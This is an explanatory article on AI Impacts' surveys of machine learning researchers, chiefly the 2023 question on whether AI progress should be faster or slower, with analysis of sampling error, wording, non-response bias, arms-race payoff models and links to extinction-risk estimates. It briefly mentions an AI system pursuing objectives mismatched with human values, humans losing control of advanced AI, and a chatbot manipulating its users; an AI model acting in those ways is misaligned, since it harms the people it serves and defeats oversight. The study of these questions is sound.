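# The AI Impacts survey question on whether AI progress should be faster or slower

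## What the 2022 survey asked about the pace of AI

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring survey of published machine learning researchers. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, whose lead researcher is Katja Grace, ran it with outside collaborators in 2016 and repeated it in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Respondents mostly forecast when machines will be able to do a given task and whether the consequences for humanity will be good or bad. The 2023 round added a question about which rate of AI progress over five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future, and the answers split almost evenly between slower and faster. The published material from 2022 contains no such question, though that round addressed the subject indirectly in several ways.

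For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. It had randomly split the conferences' authors with another team running its own survey. AI Impacts received 738 responses, some of them partial, between 12 June and 3 August 2022, a 17% response rate, according to the results page for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2025 journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, reports that 536 of the respondents (73%) finished the survey.

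Each participant saw a random subset of the questions, which kept the survey to roughly 15 minutes. Almost every result is therefore based on fewer than the full 738 participants. The question on the long-run impact of advanced AI got 559 answers, the one on the priority of safety research got 263, and one of the questions on extinction got only 149.

Many questions depend on a term that AI Impacts defined for the survey, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). HLMI exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition excludes tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. It concerns feasibility, not adoption, so HLMI could arrive well before employers use it.

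### Forecasts, causes and preferences

A survey can ask how fast AI will advance, what drives the advance, or how fast AI should advance. These are separate questions, though people sometimes confuse them. For example, a researcher can expect rapid progress and dread it.

The 2022 survey asked a great deal about how fast AI will advance. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2059, assuming that science continues without major disruption. Grace (2022) noted in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that people asked for the number of years until a fixed probability gave an aggregate estimate of 29 years, while people asked for probabilities at fixed years gave one of 46. This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its substance. The same data may contain a larger one. When AI Impacts asked about the full automation of all occupations,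 which sounds like nearly the same event as HLMI, the 50% date was 2164.

AI Impacts asked respondents to estimate how much less progress in AI capabilities there would have been over the past decade with less of some input. The median answers were 25% less progress with half the research effort, 35% less with half the funding, and 50% less with either half the work on training datasets or half the progress in algorithms. Hardware had the largest median, 60%, but that question asked about a period in which computing costs fell by a factor of 20, and supposed they had fallen by a factor of 5 instead. On a logarithmic scale, costs would have fallen about half as far.

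These medians are weak evidence that having fewer researchers would slow AI only a little and more expensive hardware would slow it a lot. The full questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) includes worked examples that differ between items. Someone who thinks progress is proportional to the number of researchers is told to write 50, while someone who thinks it is proportional to the cheapness of hardware is told to write 75. Numbers like these can pull answers towards them. Grace and colleagues also report many more answers of 0% and 100% to this set of questions than they expected, and suspect that some people misunderstood it. Respondents' views on which inputs mattered also don't show whether they would have welcomed less progress.

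The question in the 2022 survey that came closest to asking how fast AI should progress was "How much should society prioritize AI safety research ..." The questionnaire defined AI safety research as AI research aimed primarily at minimising the risks of AI systems and not at improving their capabilities. Its four examples were making algorithms easier for people to interpret, studying long-term existential risks, formal verification of AI, and policy research on how to maximise the public benefits. AI Impacts published the following answers, with those from 2016 for comparison.

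| Priority for AI safety research | 2022 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Much less | 2% | 5% |
| Less | 9% | 8% |
| About the same | 20% | 38% |
| More | 35% | 35% |
| Much more | 33% | 14% |

The combined share for "more" and "much more" is 69% on the results page and 68% in the journal article. Rounding could easily produce this difference, which is also well within the sampling error of about six points either way for 263 answers. The rise from 49% in 2016 is much larger than that error, and nearly all of it is in "much more".

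This majority does not show support for slower AI, because the item concerns the priority of one kind of research. Society could give that research more money and people while the rest of the field continued at the same speed or sped up. Respondents who agreed that a danger was serious also did not necessarily agree on what to do about it now. AI Impacts showed them an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable system may pursue an objective that does not match human values. About 58% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, but only 27% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 40% thought it less valuable.

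### The record on the pace question

The 2022 questionnaire has no question on whether AI progress should be faster or slower. Its questions about speed cover the future course of technology, the causes of past progress, and whether a respondent's own area moved faster in the first or second half of their career. The results page doesn't include one either. When Grace announced the results in August 2022, she described the survey as close to the 2016 one apart from "a couple of new questions", and the two she then described were about extinction.

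Later publications are consistent with the pace question being new in 2023. Grace and colleagues date the question to that year and give answers only for it. For repeated items, such as the priority of safety research, they give figures for both 2022 and 2023. Their list of discarded answers has an entry for the pace question under 2023 but none under 2022. The results page for AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also notes that some participants received questions that were not in the 2022 round.

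People who had taken part in the 2016 survey, or in a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, received a slightly longer questionnaire in 2022, with extra questions to match the 2019 one. AI Impacts' results page does not report the results for these questions separately. Nothing suggests that any of them asked about the pace of AI progress, so a figure for researchers' preferred pace dated 2022 is most likely the 2023 result with the wrong year.

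### How much risk researchers saw in 2022

The 2022 round measured how researchers rated the stakes. Respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the worst. The median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 5%, and the mean was 14% because a minority gave very large numbers. 48% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 25% put it at zero. On average, respondents leaned towards optimism, with 50% of the probability on the two good outcomes and 31% on the two bad ones.

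Grace added the two new questions because the phrase "extremely bad", which can include disasters short of extinction, had come to seem ambiguous. One asked for the probability that AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species, and the median answer was 5%. The other asked for the probability that this happens through human inability to control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because it covers only one way the outcome could happen. However, separate random groups of about 150 people answered the two questions, so the medians don't show that any individual was inconsistent. AI Impacts suggested that the discrepancy came from either noise or people's tendency to find a more detailed story more probable. In either case the medians are rough, but they suggest that many respondents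 had something like extinction in mind when they filled in the "extremely bad" box.

### The argument over slowing AI, 2022–23

Grace (2022) used these numbers in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a December 2022 argument about the pace of AI. She complained that people who feared extinction from AI had tended to dismiss slowing it down without much thought. She used "slowing" broadly to mean making less progress overall, shifting effort from dangerous projects to other work, or halting some category of research until people could be confident it was safe.

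In much of the essay, Grace answers objections. Three came from the writer Scott Alexander: that a slowdown would fall mainly on the United States and on the more careful companies, leaving the lead to someone worse; that coordinating the whole world is extremely hard; and that safety advocates who campaigned for a slowdown would lose the friendship of the people who build AI. Grace had also heard that any delay would be too short to matter, that regulators understand too little about advanced AI, and that such AI would reduce other threats to human survival.

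Some of her acquaintances went further and argued that fast progress is safer. If developers build whatever they can as soon as they can, there may be fewer sudden jumps in capability. Safety research may also work best when dangerous systems are close, so it would be wasteful to use up a limited ability to delay too early. Grace thought these arguments were plausible but could easily be wrong, and she did not try to settle them. They matter for any survey on pace because a researcher who accepts them can fear AI and still want it to arrive faster.

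Grace mainly criticized the idea of an arms race. In her simplest model, two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds gives up one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other, so building is always the better choice. In a second version, which she called the suicide race, everything is destroyed if anyone builds and both players lose ten units, so nobody has a reason to build. In a third version, there is an even chance of destruction if anyone builds. The payoffs to one player are as follows.

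| What the players do | Arms race | Suicide race | Even chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This player builds alone | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the other builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the last column the best move is to copy the other player, so mutual restraint can hold if each side trusts the other to keep to it. On these payoffs the game remains an arms race as long as the chance of destruction is below 45%, and the survey's median researcher put the risk at 5% or 10%. But Grace acknowledged that the numbers were invented, and the value assigned to extinction matters most. If a player counts extinction as a loss of more than 170 units instead of ten, a 5% chance is enough to turn the arms race into the game where copying is best. The model cannot determine which valuation is right, but it does show that the existence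 of a rival does not by itself make racing rational.

Grace also built a richer model in which each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities. In one example, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts all its effort into capabilities, and half of the other side's safety work carries over to the rival. That side's best policy is still to put all its effort into safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning. She also pointed to evidence outside the models: societies have held back some technologies despite their apparent value, including human cloning, nuclear energy and some vaccine research. She could "go either way" on near-term efforts to slow AI, and her tentative guess was yes.

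Grace used the survey to address whether AI researchers would see a push for caution as a betrayal. If the median researcher saw a 5–10% chance that the field would cause human extinction, she argued, then pushing for caution meant cooperating with many of them. She was inferring what researchers would want from what they feared. The 2022 survey gave her no direct evidence of what they wanted, because AI Impacts had not asked about it.

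The argument reached a much wider audience within months. On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter gathered over 50,000 signatures in less than two months. The same year, Grace argued against the arms-race analogy in Time, responding to the worry that a careful lab that pauses will only leave the future to a reckless one.

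Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, found that the number of signatures on the letter was a poor measure of opinion on pace. They emailed 143 of the early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and several thought it was the wrong request. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Most had signed to get the attention of regulators and the public, or to give companies some cover for being cautious. They all agreed that AI development was moving too fast, but Struckman and Kupiec had heard only from people who signed, and researchers who wanted the current speed or a faster one had no equivalent letter to sign.

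## How researchers answered the pace question in 2023

AI Impacts asked the pace question in October 2023, in a round almost four times the size of the 2022 one. Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at NeurIPS, ICML or one of four venues new to the survey (ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*). They found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. In total, 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

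Before the main mailing, AI Impacts tried the survey on two random groups of about 1,000 people each, offering one group $50 and the other nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts offered everyone $50 to complete the survey, which took about 16 minutes. The main invitations went out on 15 October, and the survey closed on 24 October.

As in 2022, each respondent saw a random subset of the questions, and about a quarter of them saw the pace question. AI Impacts asked them what "rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", with the instruction "Assume any change in speed affects all projects equally." Respondents could pick one of five speeds or "other". AI Impacts published the percentages below, and the headcounts are calculated from them.

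| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 31 |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | 193 |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 174 |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% | 147 |
| Much faster | 15.6% | 101 |

AI Impacts gives the number of responses as 675, which almost certainly includes the 29 people who answered "other", about 4% of the total. Grace and colleagues excluded those answers, leaving 646, which matches the sum of the headcounts and fits every figure in the table. The percentages can't be based on 675 people, because the table gives 4.8% for "much slower", while 32 people out of 675 would be 4.7% and 33 would be 4.9%.

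### What the numbers support

The responses can be accurately summarized in three ways. More respondents chose one of the faster options (38.4%) than one of the slower options (34.7%), but the median answer was "current speed" and the most common single answer was "somewhat slower".

The gap between the two sides is 3.7 points, or 24 people, which is fewer than the 29 who chose "other". Both shares come from the same sample and each person could pick only one side, so the standard error of the gap is the square root of (a + b − (a − b)²)/n, where a and b are the two shares and n is the number of people. With 646 people, the standard error is 3.4 points and the 95% margin is about 6.6 points either way. (With 675 people, the margin would be 6.4.) The true gap could plausibly be anything from 3 points in favour of slower to 10 points in favour of faster, so the sample does not show which side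 is larger.

By the same formula, "much faster" led "much slower" by 10.8 points, with a margin of error of 3.4. "Somewhat slower" led "somewhat faster" by 7.1 points, with a margin of error of 5.6. The second result is less certain because its interval comes fairly close to zero. Together, the results suggest that researchers who wanted a small change tended to want slower progress, while those who wanted a big change mostly wanted faster progress.

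Whether the answers lean towards faster progress depends on how much weight the extreme answers get. The numbers of respondents who chose faster and slower show no clear lean. Scoring the answers from −2 for "much slower" to +2 for "much faster" gives a slight lean towards faster, with an average of 0.15 and a margin of 0.09. That score assumes "much faster" is twice as far from the current speed as "somewhat faster", but respondents were not told this.

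The median answer, "current speed", is much more secure than the most common answer, "somewhat slower", which led "current speed" by only 19 people. Even at the top of their margins of error, the faster options total only 42% and the slower options 38%, so neither side is near a majority. About 80% of respondents chose the current speed or one step away from it.

### What the wording rules out

Because of how the question was worded, these figures don't support most of the conclusions people might want to draw from them in arguments about policy.

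The question asked which pace would make respondents feel "most optimistic", not which policies they supported. A researcher might feel most hopeful about a slower pace and still oppose laws to slow AI, perhaps because the laws would be intrusive or would delay medical treatments. The 34.7% who chose a slower pace is therefore not the share who support restrictions, nor is the 38.4% who chose a faster pace the share who want subsidies or lighter regulation. The answers also don't show how strongly respondents felt. Someone who picked "somewhat slower" could be almost as hopeful about the current speed, or could be frightened by it.

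Summaries can easily lose this distinction. Grace and colleagues write in the journal article about the speeds respondents "would prefer", and a table caption in their January 2024 preprint describes disagreement over which rate would be "best for humanity's future". Both phrases are a little stronger than the wording respondents read.

Respondents were told to assume that all projects change speed equally, which removes the worry about rivals that was central to the 2022–23 argument over slowing AI. A researcher who would oppose a pause that applied only to American companies could consistently answer "much slower" here. So the answers don't show support for one country or company slowing down alone, or for speeding up to get ahead of a rival.

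The same instruction excludes selective policies. Someone who wants slower progress on the largest language models and faster progress on medical AI can only answer "other". It is also unclear whether safety research counts as one of the projects. If it does, a slower pace would give safety researchers more time but less progress per year, which would weaken one of the main reasons for wanting a delay.

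"Current speed" has at least two meanings. In the same survey, 60% of respondents said their own area of AI had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it, and 17% said the first half was faster. If progress is accelerating, keeping the current speed could mean letting the acceleration continue, or it could mean holding each year's gains at the 2023 level. Researchers who meant the latter want less progress than there would be if the trend continued, so they arguably belong with those who favored slower progress.

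The middle group, who preferred the current speed, is large enough to give either side a majority. Including this group, 65% of researchers did not want a slowdown and 62% did not want to speed up. Both figures are correct, but neither shows support for leaving policy as it was. The current speed in the question was that of late 2023, at the end of a year that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the answers can't be applied to the speed of progress at a later date.

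The question covered only the next five years, so the answers apply to the period up to late 2028. They do not show what respondents thought about a permanent ban, or about how fast AI should advance once it is close to human level, which most expected to happen later. The pooled forecast put the chance of HLMI at 50% by 2047, but also at 10% by 2027, within the five years.

AI Impacts also didn't specify how the speed would change or by how much. "Somewhat slower" could mean 10% slower or half as fast. The slowdown could come from a licensing system, a limit on computing power or a fall in investment, and researchers who agree on the speed might disagree completely about these. The result therefore doesn't show support for any particular measure, including the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had called for that March.

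Another wording of the pace question might have produced different answers. The framing effect in the HLMI forecasts appeared again in 2023, when asking for years gave an aggregate forecast of 17 years and asking for probabilities gave 34. However, when AI Impacts added research on bias to the examples of AI safety research shown to half the respondents, their answers about the priority of safety research did not measurably change. The pace question looks more like the safety question, since both offer five ordered options and neither asks for a probability. But Grace and colleagues report only one wording of the pace question, so the effect of its wording is unknown.

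AI Impacts tested its new questions in interviews, asking computer science graduate students and others to think aloud as they answered. This should catch wording that confuses people, but it is less likely to catch a phrase like "current speed", which two people can both find clear but interpret differently.

### How others reported the result

The pace question got little publicity at first. AI Impacts highlighted six findings when it announced the survey, and mentioned the pace question only in a list of other questions that the paper covered. The preprint's abstract mentioned disagreement about whether faster or slower progress would be better, but the abstract of the 2025 journal article does not.

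The survey found no majority of researchers in favor of slowing AI progress, though a reader of VentureBeat's article could reasonably guess that there was one. The technology news site reported that many researchers were surprised and increasingly concerned by AI's rapid progress, but it left out the pace question.

The Decoder, an online magazine about AI, reported the figures in *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is*. The article first described the field as undecided, with about 35% on each side. It then pointed out that the "much faster" group was three times the size of the "much slower" group, which makes the field sound keen to accelerate. Leading with the most popular answer, "somewhat slower", could have given the opposite impression.

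The results better support the account of an undecided field, although "about 35%" understates the share who wanted faster progress. The threefold difference between the two extreme groups is well outside sampling error, but together those groups make up only a fifth of the answers. The Decoder also presented the result as bearing on whether AI development needs a pause. The survey question did not offer a pause as an option, and only 31 people chose the nearest one, "much slower". Most of the 35% who favored slower progress wanted it to be only somewhat slower.

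The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, read the same figures as showing that support for slowing down was "if anything a tiny bit negative". That is fair for this sample, but the gap is too small to generalize to all researchers. The post's explanation is that if HLMI is not due until 2047, slowing down between 2024 and 2029 does not look like a good strategy, even to someone who takes the danger seriously. On this account, people who expect HLMI within about ten years should want to slow down, those who expect it in ten to 25 years should want roughly the current pace, and those who think it is further off should want to speed up for now. This is plausible, but it is a guess about how individuals reason and can't be tested using the overall percentages. The blogger wanted to see the breakdown too.

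### Researchers who did not respond

The margins above account only for chance in which respondents saw the question. They do not account for the 85% of contacted researchers who did not take the survey. If those researchers hold different views from the respondents, the result has non-response bias, and adding more respondents of the same kind would not remove it.

In the Effective Altruism Forum comments on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the main dispute about the 2023 survey was whether its respondents were representative. A reader posting as lilly argued that researchers who were unconcerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey, and would have answered it differently. The reader also noted that some leading medical journals expect response rates above 60%, and suggested inviting about 4,000 people and offering each $100. Grace replied that AI Impacts had tried $100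 the year before, and that if anything it had lowered the response rate.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, tried to estimate how large the bias could be. About 40% of respondents had put at least a 10% chance on something as bad as extinction. For the true figure to be 20%, worried researchers would have to be about three times as likely to respond as the rest, which Christiano thought implausible for a survey presented as being about progress in AI. Response rates differed between demographic groups by a factor of at most about 1.5. A bias of that size would put the true figure at perhaps 30% or 50%, depending on its direction.

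Christiano's argument is reassuring about the risk estimates, but much less so about the pace question, because the two sides are so close. If researchers who favoured faster progress were only 11% more likely to respond than those who favoured slower progress, the two sides would be equal among everyone AI Impacts contacted. If people on the slower side were 1.5 times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true split would be about 26% for slower and 43% for faster. If people on the faster side were 1.5 times as likely to respond instead, it would be about 40% for slower and 29% for faster. Non-response of this size could therefore decide which side is ahead, but in both cases the median answer is still "current speed" and neither side has a majority.

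AI Impacts responded to the general criticism in a methodology *FAQ* published in 2025. According to the *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The use of payments, an advance notice and repeated reminders was meant to attract people with no special interest in the subject. Of those who started answering, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, and they could have seen at most the first three pages.

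These are good reasons to doubt that many people quit when they saw questions about extinction, but they are weaker for the pace question. The invitation was vague enough not to reveal an interest in risk, but it did mention AI progress, and researchers with strong feelings about its speed might have been more or less likely to respond. The emails also included some of the organizers' names and links to earlier rounds, so recipients could find out more.

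There is a little direct evidence that people skipped the survey for this kind of reason. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined the survey a link to explain why, and 12 did. Two wanted, among other motives, to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including advocacy for slowing AI. Twelve replies out of tens of thousands of invitations are too few to measure a bias, but they show how opponents of a slowdown could be underrepresented, which would make support for faster progress look smaller than it is.

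The best available check compares the people who answered in 2023 with those who did not. Grace and colleagues took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and looked up public information about their sex, region, career stage, citations and place of work. The largest difference was that industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women were 66% as common, though they made up only about a tenth of either group. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

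Such differences distort a result only if the groups also hold different views, and Grace and colleagues do not break down the pace answers by group. People employed to build AI products may well be keener on faster progress, in which case the survey understates support for it. But industry and academic researchers gave the same median estimate of extinction risk, 5%, so their views on pace may not differ much either. The effect on this question is unknown, but others could investigate it, since AI Impacts has released the anonymized responses and its *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced open-source code for analysing them.

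## How views on pace relate to estimates of risk

The 2023 survey had questions on both risk and pace, so its data could show whether researchers who see more danger want slower progress. The published results don't include that comparison. They do show that a sizeable group of respondents saw a real chance of catastrophe but did not choose a slower pace.

### Risk estimates in 2023

AI Impacts asked every respondent about the long-run impact of HLMI, and 2,704 answered. As in 2022, respondents assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five possible outcomes. AI Impacts published the mean and median for each outcome.

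| Long-run impact of HLMI | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad | 9% | 5% |
| Bad on balance | 18% | 15% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| Good on balance | 29% | 25% |
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |

Grace (2023) explained in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* that the median of 5% is the probability given by the researcher in the middle of the range. People sometimes misread it as the share of researchers who expect a catastrophe. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5%, 37.8% gave it at least 10%, and one in ten gave it at least 25%.

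Most respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance were still optimistic overall. Grace and colleagues report that 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and that 48.4% of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Multiplying the two figures shows that about 33% of all respondents were optimists who saw at least that much risk. They made up 57% of everyone who did.

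The estimates depend somewhat on the wording. Each respondent also got one of three direct questions about extinction or similar disempowerment. The medians were again 5% or 10%, but the means were between 14% and 19%, well above the 9% for an extremely bad outcome. This is odd, because extinction can't be more likely than a category that includes it. People may give the worst outcome a lower probability when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes than when they are asked about it alone. The trend also depends on the question. The mean for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, but answers to the two direct questions that AI Impacts asked in both years hardly changed.

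Researchers agreed much more about safety research than about pace. Of the 1,329 people who answered the question on its priority, 70% wanted society to prioritise it more (36% more and 34% much more), 22% wanted about the same priority, and 8% wanted less. The share wanting more was only slightly higher than in 2022.

### The missing cross-tabulation

A search found no published analysis of how respondents' views on pace relate to their estimates of risk. The direct way to link the two is a cross-tabulation, a table showing how the same people's answers to two questions go together. Grace and colleagues compare risk estimates by workplace, region, seniority and how much thought respondents had given the subject, but their journal article has no table of risk estimates by pace answer. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) uses the survey's data to study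 how best to combine individual forecasts about timing into a single curve.

Anyone with the anonymised responses could compare respondents' views on pace with their estimates of risk. About 97% of respondents answered the impact question, and a random quarter of them saw the pace question, so about 630 people should have usable answers to both. If 58% of them gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, an analyst could compare roughly 365 more worried researchers with 265 less worried ones. The difference in their support for slower progress would have a margin of error of about 7.5 points. A gap of 15 points would almost certainly show up, while a gap of five points could easily be due to chance.

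Views on pace may be harder to compare with views on safety research. AI Impacts put the safety research question to only about half of the respondents, and it is unclear how many of them also saw the pace question.

### What the totals imply

The totals limit how the answers can overlap, even without a cross-tabulation. AI Impacts assigned questions at random, so the people who saw the pace question should resemble the full sample, apart from sampling error.

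An extremely bad outcome was given at least a 5% chance by 57.8% of respondents, and 34.7% chose a slower pace. Even if everyone who chose slower also saw at least a 5% risk, that leaves 57.8 − 34.7 = 23.1% of respondents who saw that much risk and did not choose slower. At least 40% of the researchers who saw that much risk therefore preferred the current speed or a faster one. Sampling error could move the 23.1% by about four points in either direction.

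This minimum depends heavily on the threshold for serious risk. At 10%, it falls to 37.8 − 34.7 = 3.1%, which is within sampling error of zero, so nearly everyone who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance could have chosen a slower pace. The direct extinction questions give higher minimums, because between 41% and 51% of respondents answered 10% or more, depending on the version. The highest of these figures gives a minimum of about 17%.

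The same arithmetic gives a firmer result for safety research. If 70% wanted it to have a higher priority and 34.7% chose a slower pace, at least 35.3% wanted more safety research without choosing slower progress, which is half of those who wanted more safety research. Similarly, since 68.3% thought good outcomes more likely than bad and only 38.4% chose a faster pace, at least 29.9% were optimistic but did not choose faster progress.

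However, the totals can't show whether views on risk and pace are related. The table below gives three ways to distribute the 57.8% who saw at least a 5% risk across the answers on pace, all consistent with the published figures.

| Pace answer | All respondents | Saw 5% or more, if unrelated to pace | If the worried favour slower | If the worried favour faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 34.7% | 20.1% | 34.7% | 0% |
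| Current speed | 26.9% | 15.5% | 23.1% | 19.4% |
| Faster | 38.4% | 22.2% | 0% | 38.4% |
| Total | 100% | 57.8% | 57.8% | 57.8% |

In the fourth column, everyone who chose slower saw at least a 5% risk and nobody who chose faster did, so worry about catastrophe would largely explain the split over pace. In the last column, the relationship is completely reversed. Neither extreme is realistic. Worried respondents are probably at least somewhat more likely to prefer slower progress, but this expectation is based on common sense rather than the published figures.

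Even a researcher who put the chance of extinction at zero could want slower progress because of other harms, so a weak link between views on pace and estimates of extinction risk would not mean that worry was unimportant. Among the 1,345 people asked about eleven possible harms over the next thirty years, 86% thought that the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of worsening economic inequality.

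### Why worried researchers might not want slower progress

AI Impacts did not ask respondents to explain their choice of pace, so any account of their reasons is a guess. Several reasons are plausible, but some fit the survey question better than others.

A researcher may expect the benefits to outweigh the danger. On average, respondents gave a 23% chance to extremely good outcomes and a 9% chance to extremely bad ones, and delay postpones the benefits. Economists have studied this trade-off, including Charles Jones in a 2023 working paper cited by Grace and colleagues, *The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk*. A simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows how two people who agree about the risk can disagree about pace.

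Suppose an ordinary year of life is worth one unit, and HLMI would make each year worth two but has a 5% chance of killing everyone as soon as it arrives. The choice is between having HLMI now and having it in five years, when it might be safer.

Someone who counts only the next 50 years, perhaps because they care mainly about people alive today, expects 95% × 50 × 2 = 95 units from having advanced AI now. Waiting five years gives them 5 units from the ordinary years and, if all goes well, 90 units from the 45 better years that follow. This total reaches 95 only if the delay removes the risk entirely, so each year of delay has to reduce the risk by roughly one percentage point to be worthwhile.

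Someone who counts the next 1,000 years expects 1,900 units from having HLMI now. Waiting gives 5 units, plus 1,990 more if all goes well, so waiting is better if the risk falls below about 4.8%, a drop of less than a quarter of a percentage point over five years. These two people give the same answer to the survey's risk question but could give opposite answers on pace, because one counts far more of the future as at stake.

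The answer also depends on the size of the benefits and the starting risk. If HLMI made each year three times as valuable, the person with the 50-year horizon would not wait five years even to eliminate the risk. If HLMI instead made each year twice as valuable and the starting risk were 10%, the same person would accept the delay as long as it brought the risk below about 5.6%.

The pace question concerned a much smaller change than this example. Progress that was 20% slower for five years would delay AI by about one year, so the losses from delay and the likely reduction in risk would both be smaller.

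The survey data could partly test whether expected benefits explain researchers' answers about pace. If they do, among researchers who gave the same probability to an extremely bad outcome, those who gave a higher probability to an extremely good one should have chosen faster progress more often.

#### Doubts about what delay would achieve

The example assumes that the risk can fall during a delay, but some researchers may doubt that it would. When AI Impacts asked again about Stuart Russell's argument on mismatched objectives, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field. Only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 30% thought it less valuable. Researchers who think the problem is real but can't make much progress on it yet have little reason to want extra time now. They might prefer a delay later, when the dangerous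 systems are closer.

Commercial progress may also help with safety. A commenter on Grace's post about the 2022 results argued that releasing AI products was speeding up alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend), because companies need it to build something useful. For example, a chatbot that manipulates its users is a bad product. On this view, slower progress would also slow part of the safety work. The argument is stronger for faults that customers notice than for dangers that would only appear in much more capable systems.

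Delay might not help much with some harms. In the 2023 survey, 73% of respondents thought authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. More years of technical research could make AI systems more reliable without making such rulers any less dangerous.

The pace question applied any change in speed to the whole field, so a slowdown would also affect work that a researcher thinks is harmless. Another reader of Grace's post thought that most machine learning research had nothing to do with dangerous AI, and compared people who blame its researchers to an anti-nuclear protester shouting at an engineer who tests car designs in simulated wind tunnels. Someone else replied that nobody knows which work will turn out to be dangerous, and that researchers are good at convincing themselves that their own is safe.

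One commenter in the same discussion defended worried researchers who stay in the field, arguing that if they left, people who cared less about safety would replace them. That may explain why someone keeps their job, but it is not a reason to avoid choosing "slower", because the question assumes everyone slows down together.

#### Safety research without delay

Researchers may also see safety research as an alternative to slowing down. At least half of those who wanted it to have a higher priority did not choose a slower pace. Giving safety research more money and people could reduce the risk without delaying the benefits. Supporting it also requires less agreement about the danger, since even someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may want more reliable AI.

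This alternative works only if safety research can catch up at the current speed, and some of the survey's results cast doubt on this. Of those asked about Russell's problem, 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Of the 912 people asked whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, 61% thought this unlikely or very unlikely. The pace question also covered the five years to 2028, so researchers who expected AI to remain that hard to understand had a reason to want its capabilities to grow more slowly during that time.

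Extra time before HLMI would be especially valuable if there were little time to correct mistakes afterwards. Respondents' median estimates were a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically (for example, tenfold) within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance within thirty years. Someone who takes the two-year possibility seriously may want as much safety work as possible done before HLMI.

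The case for delay therefore depends on whether safety research needs more time or more advanced AI systems to study. If researchers can make steady progress with existing models, slower growth in capabilities gives them more years to work before HLMI arrives. If they can learn most of what they need only from more advanced models, a slower pace mainly postpones their discoveries. Both are probably partly true, since researchers can develop methods on existing models but can't be sure those methods will work on much more capable ones. Two people could assign the same probability to an extremely bad outcome, count the same benefits and still prefer different speeds because they disagree about how much safety research depends on advanced models.

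## Evidence on preferred pace since the 2023 survey

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but a search in December 2026 found no results from that round or any later one. Its methodology *FAQ*, published on 31 October 2025, still described the 2024 results as "coming soon". The 2023 distribution is therefore the latest available from this survey, and outsiders can't yet tell whether answers have changed.

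The 2024 round probably repeated the pace question, since AI Impacts reports that its questions stay almost identical each year, apart from additions and small edits. If about 650 people answered it again, the share choosing a slower pace would have to change by more than five percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, and the gap between the slower and faster shares by more than nine. The results would also describe opinion in 2024, before most of the events below.

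### Other surveys of researchers

A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed AI researchers in June and July 2024 and first published the results in *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025). One item asked how far respondents agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible" (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). About 40% disagreed and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), leaving about 31% who were neutral or gave no answer.

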